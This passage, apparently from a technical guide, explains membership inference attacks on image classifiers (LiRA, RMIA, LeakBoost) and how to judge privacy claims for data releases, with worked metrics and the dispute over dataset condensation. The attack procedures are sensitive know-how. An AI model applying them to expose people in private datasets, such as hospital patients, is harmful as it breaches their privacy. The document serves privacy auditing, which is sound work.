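Cost is the usual complaint about LiRA. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, proposed an attack called RMIA, short for robust membership inference attack, that works with very few shadow models. It uses a large set of other images z, none of them members, as a yardstick:

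1. Divide the probability that f gives to the correct class of x by the average probability that the shadow models give it.
2. Compute the same quotient for every z.
3. Find the share of the z images for which the quotient of x is at least γ times the quotient of z, with γ set to 1 or slightly more.
4. Guess "member" if this share is at least β.

In the boat example, still with invented numbers, suppose f gives the image 0.80 and the shadow models average 0.60, so its quotient is 1.33. A comparison image with 0.90 under f and an average of 0.88 has a lower quotient, 1.02. If the boat's quotient is higher than those of 960 of 1,000 such images, its share is 0.96. With γ = 1 and β = 0.95, the attacker should expect to label about 5 percent of non-members as members, so β also sets the false positive rate. The average in step 1 should come from equal numbers of models trained with and without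 x. The offline version trains only models without x and scales their average up.

RMIA's advantage over LiRA is largest when the attacker can train only a few shadow models. Against CIFAR-10 classifiers, with a single shadow model, RMIA had an AUC of 0.686 and offline LiRA 0.532. With 254 shadow models, half of them trained on each image, the online versions were nearly equal, at 0.723 for RMIA and 0.720 for LiRA. RMIA also needs relatively few comparison images, as 2,500 worked nearly as well as 25,000.

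Carlini and colleagues reported that the offline version of LiRA, which takes less time to run, found at most 20 percent fewer members than the online version at a 0.1 percent false positive rate. But when Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the published code with 127 "out" models, the offline version got an AUC of 0.552, against 0.720 online, and they note that other groups also had trouble reproducing the original figures. They attribute the weak result to LiRA not using f's scores on other images, which would help show whether a raised score on x is unusual. Whatever the cause, a tester who ran only offline LiRA on those classifiers would have reported a result close to chance, even though the models leak a lot of membership information.

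Researchers disagree about whether RMIA is the stronger attack when compute is unlimited. Zarifzadeh and colleagues say that it beats LiRA throughout. Jebreel and Sánchez cite a later comparison in which LiRA, given more than 128 shadow models, found considerably more members than RMIA at a 0.1 percent false positive rate, including nearly all of those that RMIA found. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still treats LiRA as the state of the art when there are enough shadow models. RMIA has a clear advantage on a small compute budget, which is the relevant comparison for a release that takes a long time to compute.

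Jebreel and Sánchez caution that the attacker should set the cut-off using the shadow models alone, because tuning it on f's own members requires knowing the membership that the attack is meant to infer. They also find that LiRA flags rather different images as members when they repeat the training with another random seed, although the ranking of images from most to least exposed is steadier. A list of "the exposed patients" from one run is therefore unreliable.

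The newest attacks use the classifier's internals. *LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) starts from random noise and adjusts it until it produces nearly the same internal activations in the classifier as x does. It then gives this synthetic image, in place of x, to an existing attack that examines the classifier's gradients, the directions in which training would push its weights. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this raised the AUC from 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88. This gain is much larger than the marginal ones Jebreel and Sánchez describe for access to the weights, and it came mostly with attacks that use gradients.

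Anyone who downloads S can train a classifier on it and inspect every weight. Kravchik Taub and colleagues attacked classifiers trained directly on the images whose membership they were testing, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a classifier that saw only transformed versions. Their attack still seems worth trying on any release where the older attacks have failed.

### Every shadow model needs its own release

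All these procedures assume that the shadow models behave like f. Since f trained on S and not on T, the shadow models have to go through the same chain:

1. Toss a coin for every image in the pool. The heads form a shadow original dataset T₁.
2. Run the entire transformation on T₁, with fresh randomness and fresh starting images for any condensation, to get a shadow release S₁.
3. Train a classifier f₁ on S₁, using the recipe that an outsider would use.
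4. Query f₁ with every original image in the pool and record the score, together with whether the image was in T₁.
5. Repeat for T₂, T₃ and so on, then attack f with LiRA, RMIA or any of the others.

If the attacker has the encoding key, they should use it to create the shadow releases and to encode each picture before querying the classifier.

An attacker who skips step 2 and trains the shadow models on untransformed images, perhaps by reusing code written for ordinary classifiers, gets the wrong score distributions. Suppose the invented figures for the boat in the LiRA example came from shadow models trained on images that had gone through the release process. Shadow models trained directly on clean photographs would memorise the boat far more thoroughly, so suppose their "in" logits have a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and their "out" logits a mean of 0.5 and a standard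 deviation of 1.0. The boat's score under f is still 1.39, which is now 4.5 standard deviations below the "in" mean, and the likelihood ratio falls from 7.3 to about 0.00007. The attacker would therefore conclude with great confidence that the boat, which is a member, was not in T.

The same thing would happen to most other members, since f has fitted none of them as tightly as the clean shadow models fitted theirs. An attacker who calls every image a non-member is right on exactly half of a balanced test. A perfectly private release would produce the same accuracy, but here the cause is a miscalibrated attack. If the attack makes almost no "member" guesses, the tester should suspect the shadow models before concluding that the release protects privacy.

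Carlini and colleagues provide indirect evidence on how much the mismatch matters. They varied what the attacker knew about how f was trained. Guessing the wrong optimiser or a slightly wrong architecture made little difference. Against a ResNet-34, a common image network, shadow models using a smaller or larger version of the same design found 4 percent of members instead of 5. Guessing wrongly how the images had been altered during training had the largest effect. A release transformation changes images far more than flips and shifts do, so ignoring it should weaken the attack more.

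Training shadow models and computing shadow releases can take a long time. Carlini and colleagues needed about six minutes to train one CIFAR-10 model, so 256 models take a little over a day on one machine. If computing a release takes ten hours, 64 shadow releases take 640 hours. The tester can reduce the computation by saving every shadow model's full outputs once and reusing them for all the attacks, or by using RMIA, which gets most of its strength from one or two models. A test can also use each model in more than one role, as Aerni and colleagues did. They picked 500 CIFAR-10 training images, decided by coin toss whether to include each one in a given run, and kept the other 49,500 in every run. For each defence, they trained 64 models and treated each in turn as the target, with the remaining 63 as its shadow models. This gave them 32,000 guesses from 64 runs.

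One of the defences Aerni and colleagues tested this way trains a classifier on private images, uses it to train an image generator, and then trains a second classifier on the generator's output alone. This is close to releasing a synthetic dataset, and they repeated the whole process for each of the 64 models. Their design also holds most of the data fixed, so each run uses nearly the full dataset. Including each image with probability one half would halve it. They checked whether the fixed data gave the attacker an unfair advantage and found the effect negligible.

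### The 2018 noise study, reread

In the data obfuscation study by Zhang and colleagues, noise lowered the attack's accuracy from at least 80 percent to between 50 and 65 percent, but the attacker had taken the shortcut of preparing only on clean images. The target was a small network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, or 2,500 in a second version, and the attack used 100 shadow models and a logistic regression attack classifier.

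According to the paper proposing it, the defence works because f was trained on the noisy version of an image, so its output on the clean original will look like a non-member's. This describes a miscalibrated attack, and an attacker who knew about the noise could correct the miscalibration by adding the same kind of noise to the shadow training sets.

Their breakdown of the guesses for the 10,000-image version supports this reading. Before the noise, the attack caught every member and wrongly flagged 31 percent of non-members. Afterwards it caught 44 percent of members and flagged 26 percent of non-members. The false alarm rate changed little, so nearly all the apparent protection came from members that the attack classifier no longer recognised. Even this mismatched attack had an overall success rate of 59 percent and an attack advantage of 18 percent. The scores of members and non-members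 still differed, but the attacker was looking for the difference in the wrong place.

The 59 percent is a poor estimate of what the release leaks because it comes from a 2018 attack that applies one rule to all images and was run with mismatched shadow models. On ordinary classifiers, LiRA beats that kind of attack by four points on CIFAR-10 and eight on CIFAR-100, and matched shadow releases would probably add to that. Someone with the released images wouldn't need a classifier, since the noise left two thirds of the pixels in each one unchanged.

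### The 2020 augmentation study

Augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of each image, such as flips, crops and rotations. By 2020 researchers widely believed that it protected members, because attacks did worse on models trained this way. Yu and colleagues suspected that the attacks were querying the wrong inputs, since the model had fitted the altered copies. They therefore computed the loss on ten altered copies of each image and judged the ten losses together.

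Yu and colleagues combined the ten losses in two ways. One attack averages them and applies a cut-off. The other trains a small neural network on their moments (the average of the losses, of their squares, of their cubes and so on), which don't depend on the order of the copies. A network given the ten raw losses did barely better than the single-loss attack, because it treated the meaningless order as information.

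The target was a WRN16-8, a wide residual network, trained on CIFAR-10. Augmentation raised its accuracy on new images from 89.7 to 95.2 percent and lowered the success rate of the single-loss attack from 62.9 to 61.9 percent. Against the augmented model, averaging the ten losses gave 68.9 percent and using their moments gave 70.1 percent. Augmentation therefore appeared to improve privacy slightly when measured with the single-loss attack, but the attack that used the augmented copies did better against the augmented model than any attack in the study did against the model trained without augmentation.

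These figures slightly overstate what a real attacker could achieve, because Yu and colleagues trained the network on 200 known members and 200 known non-members of the target's own training set. A real attacker would have to use shadow models instead. Later work has kept the method but dropped the more alarming conclusion. Querying 18 altered copies is now a standard part of LiRA, though Carlini and colleagues found that a mirrored copy alone gives most of the benefit. They also found that models trained with heavier augmentation are harder to attack, even when the attacker uses the copies. *Membership-Doctor* found the same on CIFAR-10. Its attack with copies raised the success rate from 63.6 to 67.8 percent for models trained with flips and crops, but only from 56.0 to 56.9 percent for those trained with heavier random alterations. The best attack on models trained without augmentation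 succeeded 82.8 percent of the time.

A tester can use the same idea for a noisy or blurred release. The tester makes ten versions of the clean original with fresh noise of the same kind, queries f with all of them, averages the logits, and does the same with every shadow model. None of the ten will match the copy in S, but they have the kind of noise f was trained on, which the clean original lacks. The tester can't easily predict whether these queries or the clean original will work better, but trying both takes little extra compute once the shadow releases exist.

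## Measuring success against the 50 percent baseline

The attack produces one guess per image, which the tester checks against the coin tosses that decided membership. Several measures can summarise the results, and one can be 50 percent while another shows that the attacker identified some members with certainty.

### Five measures from one table

Suppose a tester attacks a classifier trained on a release and collects guesses for 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The counts below are invented.

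| | Guess: "member" | Guess: "non-member" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Non-members | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

- The attack success rate is the share of right guesses: (50 + 990) / 2,000 = 52 percent.
- The true positive rate is 50 / 1,000 = 5 percent.
- The false positive rate is 10 / 1,000 = 1 percent.
- The attack advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate: 4 percent.
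- Precision is the share of "member" guesses that are right: 50 / 60 = 83 percent.

On a balanced test, the first four are linked by one formula:

success rate = (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2

Calculating the AUC requires the scores behind the guesses, because the table shows results at only one cut-off. A lower cut-off would produce more "member" guesses and raise both the true positive and false positive rates. The ROC curve plots these pairs of rates across all cut-offs. The AUC is the area under this curve and equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting half. If the tester knows only the results in the table, the curve is two straight lines that meet at that one pair of rates, and the area under them is 0.52, the same as the success rate.

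Published advantages are not always comparable because papers define the term differently. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* defines advantage as above, but *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (Li, Li and Ribeiro, 2021) defines it as the success rate minus 50 percent, which gives half the value. The attack in the table has an advantage of 4 percent under the first definition and 2 percent under the second.

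### What the trivial guess scores

The 50 percent baseline applies only when a test has equal numbers of members and non-members, as the uneven CIFAR-10 split showed. In *An Energy-Driven Framework For Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation*, Massoli and Spagnuolo (2026) used 9,000 of 10,000 simulated hospital records for their generator and held back 1,000. Always answering "member" on the full table would be right 90 percent of the time, so they tested 993 distinct profiles from each group instead.

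Accuracy can also make an attack look less informative than it is. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, always answering "non-member" is right 99 percent of the time but identifies no members. The attack in the table would be right only 98.1 percent of the time on the same candidates, even though its guesses give information about which candidates are members.

When a test has unequal numbers of members and non-members, testers should average the success rates on the two groups. This average, usually called balanced accuracy, is what the formula above calculates. For the attack in the table, it is 52 percent whatever the ratio of members to non-members, and the chance level is always 50 percent.

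### How an average hides certainty

Suppose an attacker correctly identifies a fraction r of the members, never mistakes a non-member for a member, and labels everyone else a non-member. The true positive rate is r and the false positive rate is zero, so the success rate is (1 + r) / 2.

| Share of members the attacker is sure of | Success rate | People exposed, out of 25,000 members |
|---|---|---|
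| 0.1% | 50.05% | 25 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 250 |
| 4% | 52% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 55% | 2,500 |
| 20% | 60% | 5,000 |

An attack's overall accuracy can be only 52 percent even if it correctly identifies a thousand people in the dataset without a mistake, because its guesses about everyone else may be right only half the time.

Carlini and colleagues use two imaginary attacks to show that an average success rate can hide a serious breach. One attack is always right about a known 0.1 percent of users and guesses at random about the rest. The other is right 50.05 percent of the time about any user. Both have the same overall success rate, but the second is useless, while the first is a serious breach for the people it covers. Carlini and colleagues give the AUC of an attack that is sure of 0.1 percent of members as about 51 percent, but the formula gives 50.05, so the breach is even harder to see in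 the AUC than they suggest.

An attacker with a success rate of s could be certain about a fraction 2s − 1 of the members, and possibly more if they do worse than chance on the others. Even a success rate of exactly 50 percent doesn't rule out certainty about some members. For example, an attack might flag 30 percent of members and 30 percent of non-members, while its highest scores all belong to members.

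Aerni and colleagues give an extreme example, a deliberately absurd defence that outputs only whether one particular person was in the dataset. It gives that person no privacy and everyone else complete privacy. When an attack is tested on the whole dataset, its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by no more than one divided by the number of images, so adding images makes the defence look safer. Real image collections also contain a few pictures that are far more exposed than the average.

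#### Releases that draw on few members

The same formula gives the maximum success rate for any attack when a release uses only some of the private images. In the earlier example of 500 images published from an original dataset of 25,000, recognising all 500 gave a success rate of 51 percent.

If a release draws on 500 of 25,000 members' images, no attack can score above 51 percent, even if the organisation encoded the images and the attacker could reverse the encoding perfectly. A rate of 51 percent on an encoded version of that release is therefore no evidence that the encoding protects anyone. The tester should report how many members the release draws on and print the ceiling, (1 + k/n) / 2 for k of n members, next to the measured rate. A rate of 51 percent would mean that the attack exposed every image the release used if the ceiling were 51 percent, but it might be a small leak or no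 leak if the ceiling were 100 percent.

### Sampling error

Results vary from test to test because each uses a finite number of images. If an attacker guesses at random on N images, the success rate falls within 1.96 × √(0.25/N) of 50 percent in about 95 percent of tests. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, that margin is 2.2 percentage points either way, so a success rate of 52 percent can't be distinguished from random guessing. The margin is 6.9 points with 100 of each and 0.7 points with 10,000 of each. A tester who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a true success rate of 51 percent needs about 20,000 images.

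The counts of flagged members and non-members can show whether an attack beats chance when the success rate alone cannot. The 2.2 points apply to an attacker who answers "member" about half the time. Such an attacker might flag 520 members and 480 non-members, for a success rate of 52 percent, and random guessing gives a result at least that far from 50 percent about one time in fourteen. The attack in the table also scored 52 percent, but it flagged only 60 images, and 50 of them were members. Picking 60 images at random would give about 30 members, and the chance of getting 50 or more is below one in ten million.

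Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, recommend a test that gives, for a given number of false alarms, the probability that random selection would have caught as many members as the attack did. The paper is written for staff at secure research facilities, who must decide whether a model trained on confidential records can be released. To judge a published success rate of 52 percent, a reader needs the counts of true and false positives and negatives, because two reports with the same success rate can give different results on this test.

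Small tests also make selective reporting easier. Massoli and Spagnuolo kept 299 profiles from each group for the final measurement and repeated the random split twenty times. Their chosen attack had a mean AUC of 0.498, with a standard deviation of 0.029 between splits. Another attack, based on distances between records, reached 0.548 in one split but averaged 0.492 over all twenty. A tester who ran only one split could have reported either a leak or no leak. Massoli and Spagnuolo also ran two controls that any tester could copy. In the first, they shuffled the membership labels, so there was nothing to find. In the second, they "released" an exact copy of the private records, and the attack reached an AUC of 1. The second control matters more for a claim of privacy because it shows that the test can detect a leak.

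The formula for sampling error covers only the choice of images, but retraining the classifier also changes the result. Jebreel and Sánchez attacked 256 CIFAR-10 classifiers trained by the same recipe, with measures against overfitting. The AUC of offline LiRA had a standard deviation of 1.7 points between classifiers. With tens of thousands of images in each test, the choice of images alone would account for about a quarter of a point. A narrow interval around the result for a single classifier therefore understates the uncertainty, and testers should train several classifiers.

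A confidence interval does not account for a weak attack, which is often the largest source of error. In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2020) retested two defences whose designers had used neural networks as attackers and reported success rates between 50.1 and 51.6 percent. Song and Mittal's attacks, which used simple cut-offs on the classifier's outputs, chosen separately for each class, were right between 58.6 and 74.2 percent of the time.

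### Rates below 50 percent

The further an attack's success rate is from 50 percent, in either direction, the more the attack can reveal about membership. An attacker who is right 40 percent of the time can reverse every guess and be right 60 percent of the time. No release can therefore offer better privacy than one that limits attackers to random guessing, even if the measured success rate is below 50 percent.

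The usual cause of a rate slightly below 50 is noise. With 2,000 images, 48.5 percent is unremarkable. Larger gaps need an explanation:

- The attack may have the sign wrong. This happens if members of this release get higher losses than non-members, contrary to what the attacker assumed.
- The split may be faulty, as when the non-members come from a newer scanner and are easier to classify than the members.
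- The attack may simply not work on this classifier. In the Jebreel and Sánchez experiment, offline LiRA had a mean AUC of 0.493, while online LiRA reached 0.658 against the same classifiers.

A tester who finds a success rate well below 50 percent should reverse the attack's guesses and run it again on fresh images. Reporting the reversed result on the same images inflates the success rate, because an attack with no information will score about 51 percent on average in a test of 2,000 images if the tester picks the better direction afterwards.

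#### Why an F1 score of 0.5 does not mean chance

Some evaluations report the attack's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. F1 does not count the non-members that the attack correctly rejects, so random guessing has no fixed F1 score. On a balanced test, the score from random guessing depends on how often the attacker answers "member".

| Attack on a balanced test | Success rate | F1 |
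|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for each image | 50% | 0.50 |
| Always answer "member" | 50% | 0.67 |
| Answer "member" for a random tenth | 50% | 0.17 |
| Always answer "non-member" | 50% | 0 |
| Identify a third of the members with no false alarms | 67% | 0.50 |

The first and last rows have the same F1, but the last attacker has exposed a third of the dataset with complete certainty.

Ren, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AugMixCloak*, treat an F1 of 0.5 as the mark of a successful defence. Their method protects image classifiers that several participants train together by altering any submitted picture that closely resembles a training image before classifying it. They consider an attack better the further its F1 is from 0.5, and they use a script to adjust the strength of the defence until F1 is as close to 0.5 as possible. They also report that another defence pushed F1 to zero in some cases,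 and they correctly note that the attack was then calling every image a non-member. An attack that performs at chance can have an F1 of zero or 0.5, but neither score proves that an attack is at chance.

In one of their experiments, on pictures of clothing, the four attacks had F1 scores between 0.47 and 0.53, which did not reflect a usable signal in the classifier's accuracy. The defended classifier was right on 77.7 percent of the training images and 88.4 percent of new ones, because the defence had damaged the training images so much that they were harder to classify. An attacker who answered "member" whenever the classifier was wrong would be correct on 22.3 percent of members and 88.4 percent of non-members, or 55 percent on average.

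A classifier's accuracy on members and non-members provides a useful check on any release. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker who calls an image a member exactly when the classifier labels it correctly has a success rate of (1 + g) / 2, where g is the classifier's accuracy on members minus its accuracy on non-members. If the classifier labels 85 percent of the original images correctly and 79 percent of comparable new ones, this attack succeeds 53 percent of the time, so a reported "best attack" of 50 percent would be inconsistent with those two accuracies.

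### Precision depends on how many candidates are members

Precision answers the question that an accused person would ask: given that the attack has flagged this image, how likely is it to be a member? The answer depends on how many of the candidates were members to begin with. If the proportion is p, then

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For the attack in the first table, with rates of 5 and 1 percent, precision is 83 percent when half the candidates are members. When one candidate in ten is a member it is 36 percent, and when one in a hundred is, it is about 5 percent. Among 100,000 candidates with 1,000 members, the attack flags 50 members and 990 other people.

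*Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) argues that members are usually a small minority when membership is sensitive. In its example of an epidemic, the members are patients admitted to a hospital with symptoms, and the non-members are everyone else in the city. The paper shows that an attack can have an advantage of 98 percent, close to the maximum, and a precision of only about 50 percent. This happens because the attack catches nearly every member but also wrongly flags 1 percent of non-members, who outnumber members a hundred to one.

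*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) describes the opposite case, in which an attacker knows that someone took part in one of two medical studies of different conditions and wants to know which. The candidates are then close to evenly balanced, so the balanced figure of 83 percent is the right one.

A low proportion of members makes a given leak less harmful, and an organisation can fairly say so when an attacker would have to search a whole population. But the 5 percent figure isn't good evidence that the release leaks little, because the organisation doesn't choose the attacker's list of candidates. Someone who knows that a neighbour had a biopsy at that hospital last spring starts with a much shorter list. The attack multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR, which is 5 here, whatever the starting odds. A tester should publish both rates so that readers can work out the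 precision for the attacker they are worried about.

The strictest precision standards effectively limit the false positive rate. Jebreel and colleagues require 95 percent precision when one candidate in ten is a member, which means an attack's true positive rate must be at least 171 times its false positive rate. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, the factor is 1,881. An attack that wrongly flags 1 percent of non-members can't reach either ratio, even if it finds every member. Unless attackers already have a short list of likely members, they can confidently identify members only at very low false positive rates.

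### The case for low false positive rates

Carlini and colleagues argued that testers should judge attacks by their true positive rate at a fixed, very low false positive rate, such as 0.1 or 0.001 percent, instead of by success rate or AUC. In their view, an attack succeeds if it reliably exposes a few people in a sensitive dataset, but not if it is unreliably right about many. The success rate gives false positives and missed members equal weight, but a false positive usually harms the attacker more. They note that other areas of computer security have long judged detectors by their true positive rate at low false positive rates. They also prefer these two rates to precision because the rates don't depend on the proportion of members, which is often unknown.

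Success rate and performance at low false positive rates can rank attacks differently. The loss-threshold attack had a 59.4 percent success rate on CIFAR-10 but did no better than chance at any false positive rate below 20 percent. An older attack that makes confident guesses only about unusual images had a success rate of just 53.5 percent, but it found 2.2 percent of the members at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. The AUC is also a poor guide to performance at low false positive rates, because more than half of it comes from cut-offs that wrongly flag over half of the non-members, which no sensible attacker would use.

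The ranking of classifiers also changes with the metric. Carlini and colleagues attacked models that were all perfectly accurate on their training data. On new images, the CIFAR-10 model was 90 percent accurate and the ImageNet model 65 percent. The attack's AUC was higher against the ImageNet model, as its larger gap between training and test accuracy would suggest, but at low false positive rates the CIFAR-10 model was easier to attack.

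More recent experiments by Jebreel and Sánchez show the same disagreement. An attacker with no information would score 0.1 percent in the last column of this table.

| Classifier | Attack | AUC | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | One cut-off for all images | 0.600 | 0.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | Offline LiRA | 0.556 | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained, with measures against overfitting | Online LiRA | 0.566 | 0.52% |
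| Traffic signs, ordinary training | Online LiRA | 0.531 | 0.27% |
| Traffic signs, pretrained, with measures against overfitting | Online LiRA | 0.517 | 0.11% |

The single cut-off has the highest AUC of these attacks, but at a low false positive rate it identifies members no better than random guessing. Only the last row is close to chance on both measures, and it comes from a classifier that is about 99 percent accurate on both training and new images.

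#### How many images a rate of 0.1 percent needs

In a test with 1,000 non-members, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent is one false alarm, which is too few to measure the rate. The standard deviation of the number of false alarms is roughly the square root of the expected number. With 10,000 non-members, a tester expects ten false alarms, give or take six (two standard deviations), so the rate is uncertain by about 60 percent. Reducing that to 20 percent takes about 100,000 non-members. Showing only that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes fewer, since 3,000 non-members with no false alarms are enough for 95 percent confidence.

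Results based on one or two false alarms are unreliable. If an attack flags five members and one non-member out of 1,000 of each, its true positive rate is five times its false positive rate, but picking six images at random would give five or more members about one time in nine. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports how test size affects such figures. A false positive rate of 0.01 percent allows two false alarms among 25,000 non-members and five among 55,000. The attack found a larger share of members at that rate in the larger test, even though it had more candidates to sort through.

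Few private collections have tens of thousands of images to spare. Evaluators can instead repeat the release and the training and pool the guesses. Aerni and colleagues collected 32,000 guesses from 500 images this way. Half of the guesses concerned non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1 percent means about sixteen false alarms. Guesses about the same image are related, so these 16,000 non-member guesses provide somewhat less evidence than guesses about 16,000 separate images would.

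#### What recent evaluations report

The recommendation has become standard practice in research on attacks. Kravchik Taub and colleagues use the true positive rate at low false positive rates as a main measure, along with the area under the low end of the ROC curve, which they consider more stable than a single point. They include the full AUC only for comparison with older work. Evaluations of releases have begun to follow. Massoli and Spagnuolo set cut-offs intended to give false positive rates of 1 and 5 percent. At these cut-offs, they identified 0.9 and 5.2 percent of members, with actual false positive rates of 0.8 and 4.6 percent. Both results are near chance and are stronger evidence than the AUC alone, though 1 percent of the 299 profiles is only about three profiles.

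One weakness of the measure is that its results depend on how the cut-off is set. Jebreel and Sánchez aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001 percent on CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with measures against overfitting. When they set the cut-off using the scores of the classifier under attack, there were no false positives, so precision was 100 percent by construction. When they set it using shadow models, as a real attacker must, the false positive rate averaged 0.033 percent and varied widely between classifiers. Precision fell to 91 percent when one in ten candidates was a member, and to 67 percent when one in a hundred was. Auditors can reasonably report figures from cut-offs tuned on the target, as long as they state that these describe the best case for the attacker.

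Another limitation is that the measure is still an average over all members, so it can miss a handful of badly exposed images, just as the success rate can. Repeating an attack gives some idea of which images those are. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) ran each attack several times with different random choices and looked for members that every run had flagged. For most attacks, there were fewer than ten at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and fewer than fifty at 1 percent. Precision rose sharply as the list shrank. An attacker who can repeat the attack can therefore discard most of the flagged images and trust the rest much more than the precision of a single run would justify.

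## Condensed images: a disputed privacy claim

The best-known dispute over an attack result near 50 percent is about dataset condensation. In 2022, Dong and colleagues reported an attack advantage of about zero for condensed images, in a paper that won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Carlini and colleagues answered the same year with *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, the note that sets out the coin-toss protocol. They argued that the experiments gave no significant evidence that condensation protects members better than a trivial alternative. Most of the disagreement is about what to compare the measurements with, since few of the individual measurements are in doubt.

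### How distribution matching works

The method at the centre of the dispute comes from Zhao and Bilen (2021), in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching*. They wanted to make training cheaper, and Zhao later co-wrote the privacy paper. The method works as follows:

1. Create a few synthetic images for each class, for example as random noise, and give each one a fixed label.
2. Draw a neural network ψ with random weights. Nobody trains it. It only turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features.
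3. For each class, pick a random batch of real images and a random batch of synthetic ones, and apply the same random alteration A, such as a crop or a rotation, to both.
4. Average the features of each batch, take the squared distance between the two averages, and add up these distances over the classes.
5. Change the pixels of the synthetic images slightly, in the direction that reduces the sum.
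6. Repeat from step 2 with a new random network.

Within each class, the method therefore looks for the synthetic set S that minimises the average, over many random networks and alterations, of

‖ (1/|T|) Σ ψ(A(x)) − (1/|S|) Σ ψ(A(s)) ‖²

where x runs over the real images and s over the synthetic ones. The private images enter only as averages, so no synthetic image has a particular photograph as its target. Random networks are good enough for this because they tend to give images of the same class similar features.

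Distribution matching is also 45 times faster than an older technique that matches gradients instead of features. The older technique needed 15 GPU hours to learn 500 synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and distribution matching needed about 20 minutes. At these speeds, 256 shadow releases would take about 85 hours with distribution matching and 3,840 hours with the older technique. Dong and colleagues left the older technique out of their strongest attack because it was too slow.

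### The case for condensation

Dong and colleagues assume a capable attacker, such as a curious server that receives the condensed images for training. This attacker has the synthetic images and the trained classifier, knows what kind of images the private data contains, and can compute as many shadow releases as it likes.

Their theoretical argument starts with a simplified case in which the random network is linear, meaning it only takes weighted sums of pixels. In this case, each step moves all the synthetic images of a class in the same direction, until their average equals the average private image of that class. A synthetic image that began as noise ends up as roughly the same noise plus the class average, and a private image can influence it only through that average.

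If a class has n private images, removing one changes the average by 1/n times the distance between that image and the average of the others. The change is at most 2B/n, where B is the greatest length an image can have as a vector of pixel values. For example, if one of 2,500 photographs of horses has a pixel 100 brightness levels away from the average of the others, removing that photograph shifts the same pixel in the synthetic horses by 0.04 of a level.

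Because all m synthetic images shift by the same small amount, the total loss of any given classifier on them changes by at most 2LBm/n, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the pixels. Dong and colleagues then assume that training picks the weights at random, with a probability proportional to exp(−total loss). Under this assumption, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of classifiers trained with and without the image is of order m/n. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. With 50 synthetic images condensed from 2,500 real ones, m/n is 0.02.

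The bound omits the constants L and B, which could be large for a deep network, and covers only private images that were not used as starting points. Dong and colleagues derived a similar result for networks with one non-linear layer. For the convolutional networks used in practice, they checked by experiment that the real and synthetic averages move towards each other.

Their experiments used three datasets: CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities, which the classifier sorts by gender). They split each at random, condensed one half and kept the other as non-members. For the loss-threshold attack, they chose the cut-off on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, tested it on 2,000 other images, and repeated everything ten times. When distribution matching condensed CIFAR-10 to 50 images per class, starting from noise, the attack advantage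 was 1.06 percent with an error of 1.20, which corresponds to a success rate of 50.53 percent. Across three condensation methods and all three datasets, the average advantages ranged from −1.8 to 1.3 percent.

They also ran online LiRA against distribution matching, using 256 shadow models, each with its own condensed release, and let the attacker set the cut-off with knowledge of the true members. Many later evaluations have been less careful. In their test, the AUC stayed below 0.51 on every dataset, and at false positive rates of around 0.01 percent the attack flagged hardly more members than non-members. LiRA could still have missed a small leak, because even 256 models can't reliably measure a score gap that would give a perfect attacker a 52.5 percent success rate.

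Dong and colleagues also searched for the real faces most similar to each released synthetic face, both by pixel distance and by LPIPS, which compares images using features from a trained network. The closest matches had a similar outline but different eyes and other details. This is decent evidence that the method does not copy faces, but weaker evidence about membership, because a photograph can shift an average without the average resembling it.

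The condensed images were also useful as training data. On FashionMNIST, a classifier trained on them reached 85 percent accuracy. Classifiers trained on the same number of images from generators with a differential privacy guarantee reached 52 to 55 percent. The best published result for such a generator was 71 percent, with a synthetic set as large as the original.

Dong and colleagues also reported a serious leak when the optimiser starts from real photographs instead of noise, because the finished images stay close to those photographs. An attack that tried to tell the starting photographs from other private images had an advantage of 64 percent on CIFAR-10 and 84 percent on FashionMNIST. An organisation that condenses private images should therefore start from noise. A near-chance attack result on images that started from noise is no evidence that images that started from real photographs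 are safe to release.

### A random 1 percent does as well

As a non-private baseline, Dong and colleagues trained on a random subset of the real images. They reported an attack advantage of 92.8 percent for this baseline on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.06 percent for distribution matching.

These two figures come from different tests. Dong and colleagues scored distribution matching on members and non-members, but they scored the baseline only on members, both the randomly picked images and others that were not picked. They mention this change in passing.

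Carlini and colleagues repeated the baseline on the full set of 50,000 images, half of them members, and measured an advantage of 1.6 percent. Distribution matching does not significantly improve on that result. The distribution matching figure is an average of ten tests with 2,000 images each, and the choice of images alone gives such an average a standard error of about 0.7 points.

They add that the baseline's expected advantage can never exceed 2 percent. But their note describes the baseline as a random 1 percent of the original dataset T, which would be 250 of its 25,000 images, and an attacker who recognised all 250 would have an advantage of only 1 percent. The 2 percent ceiling and the measured value of 1.6 percent fit a subset of 500 images. This is 1 percent of the whole pool of 50,000, or 2 percent of the members, and it matches the 50 images per class in the condensation experiment.

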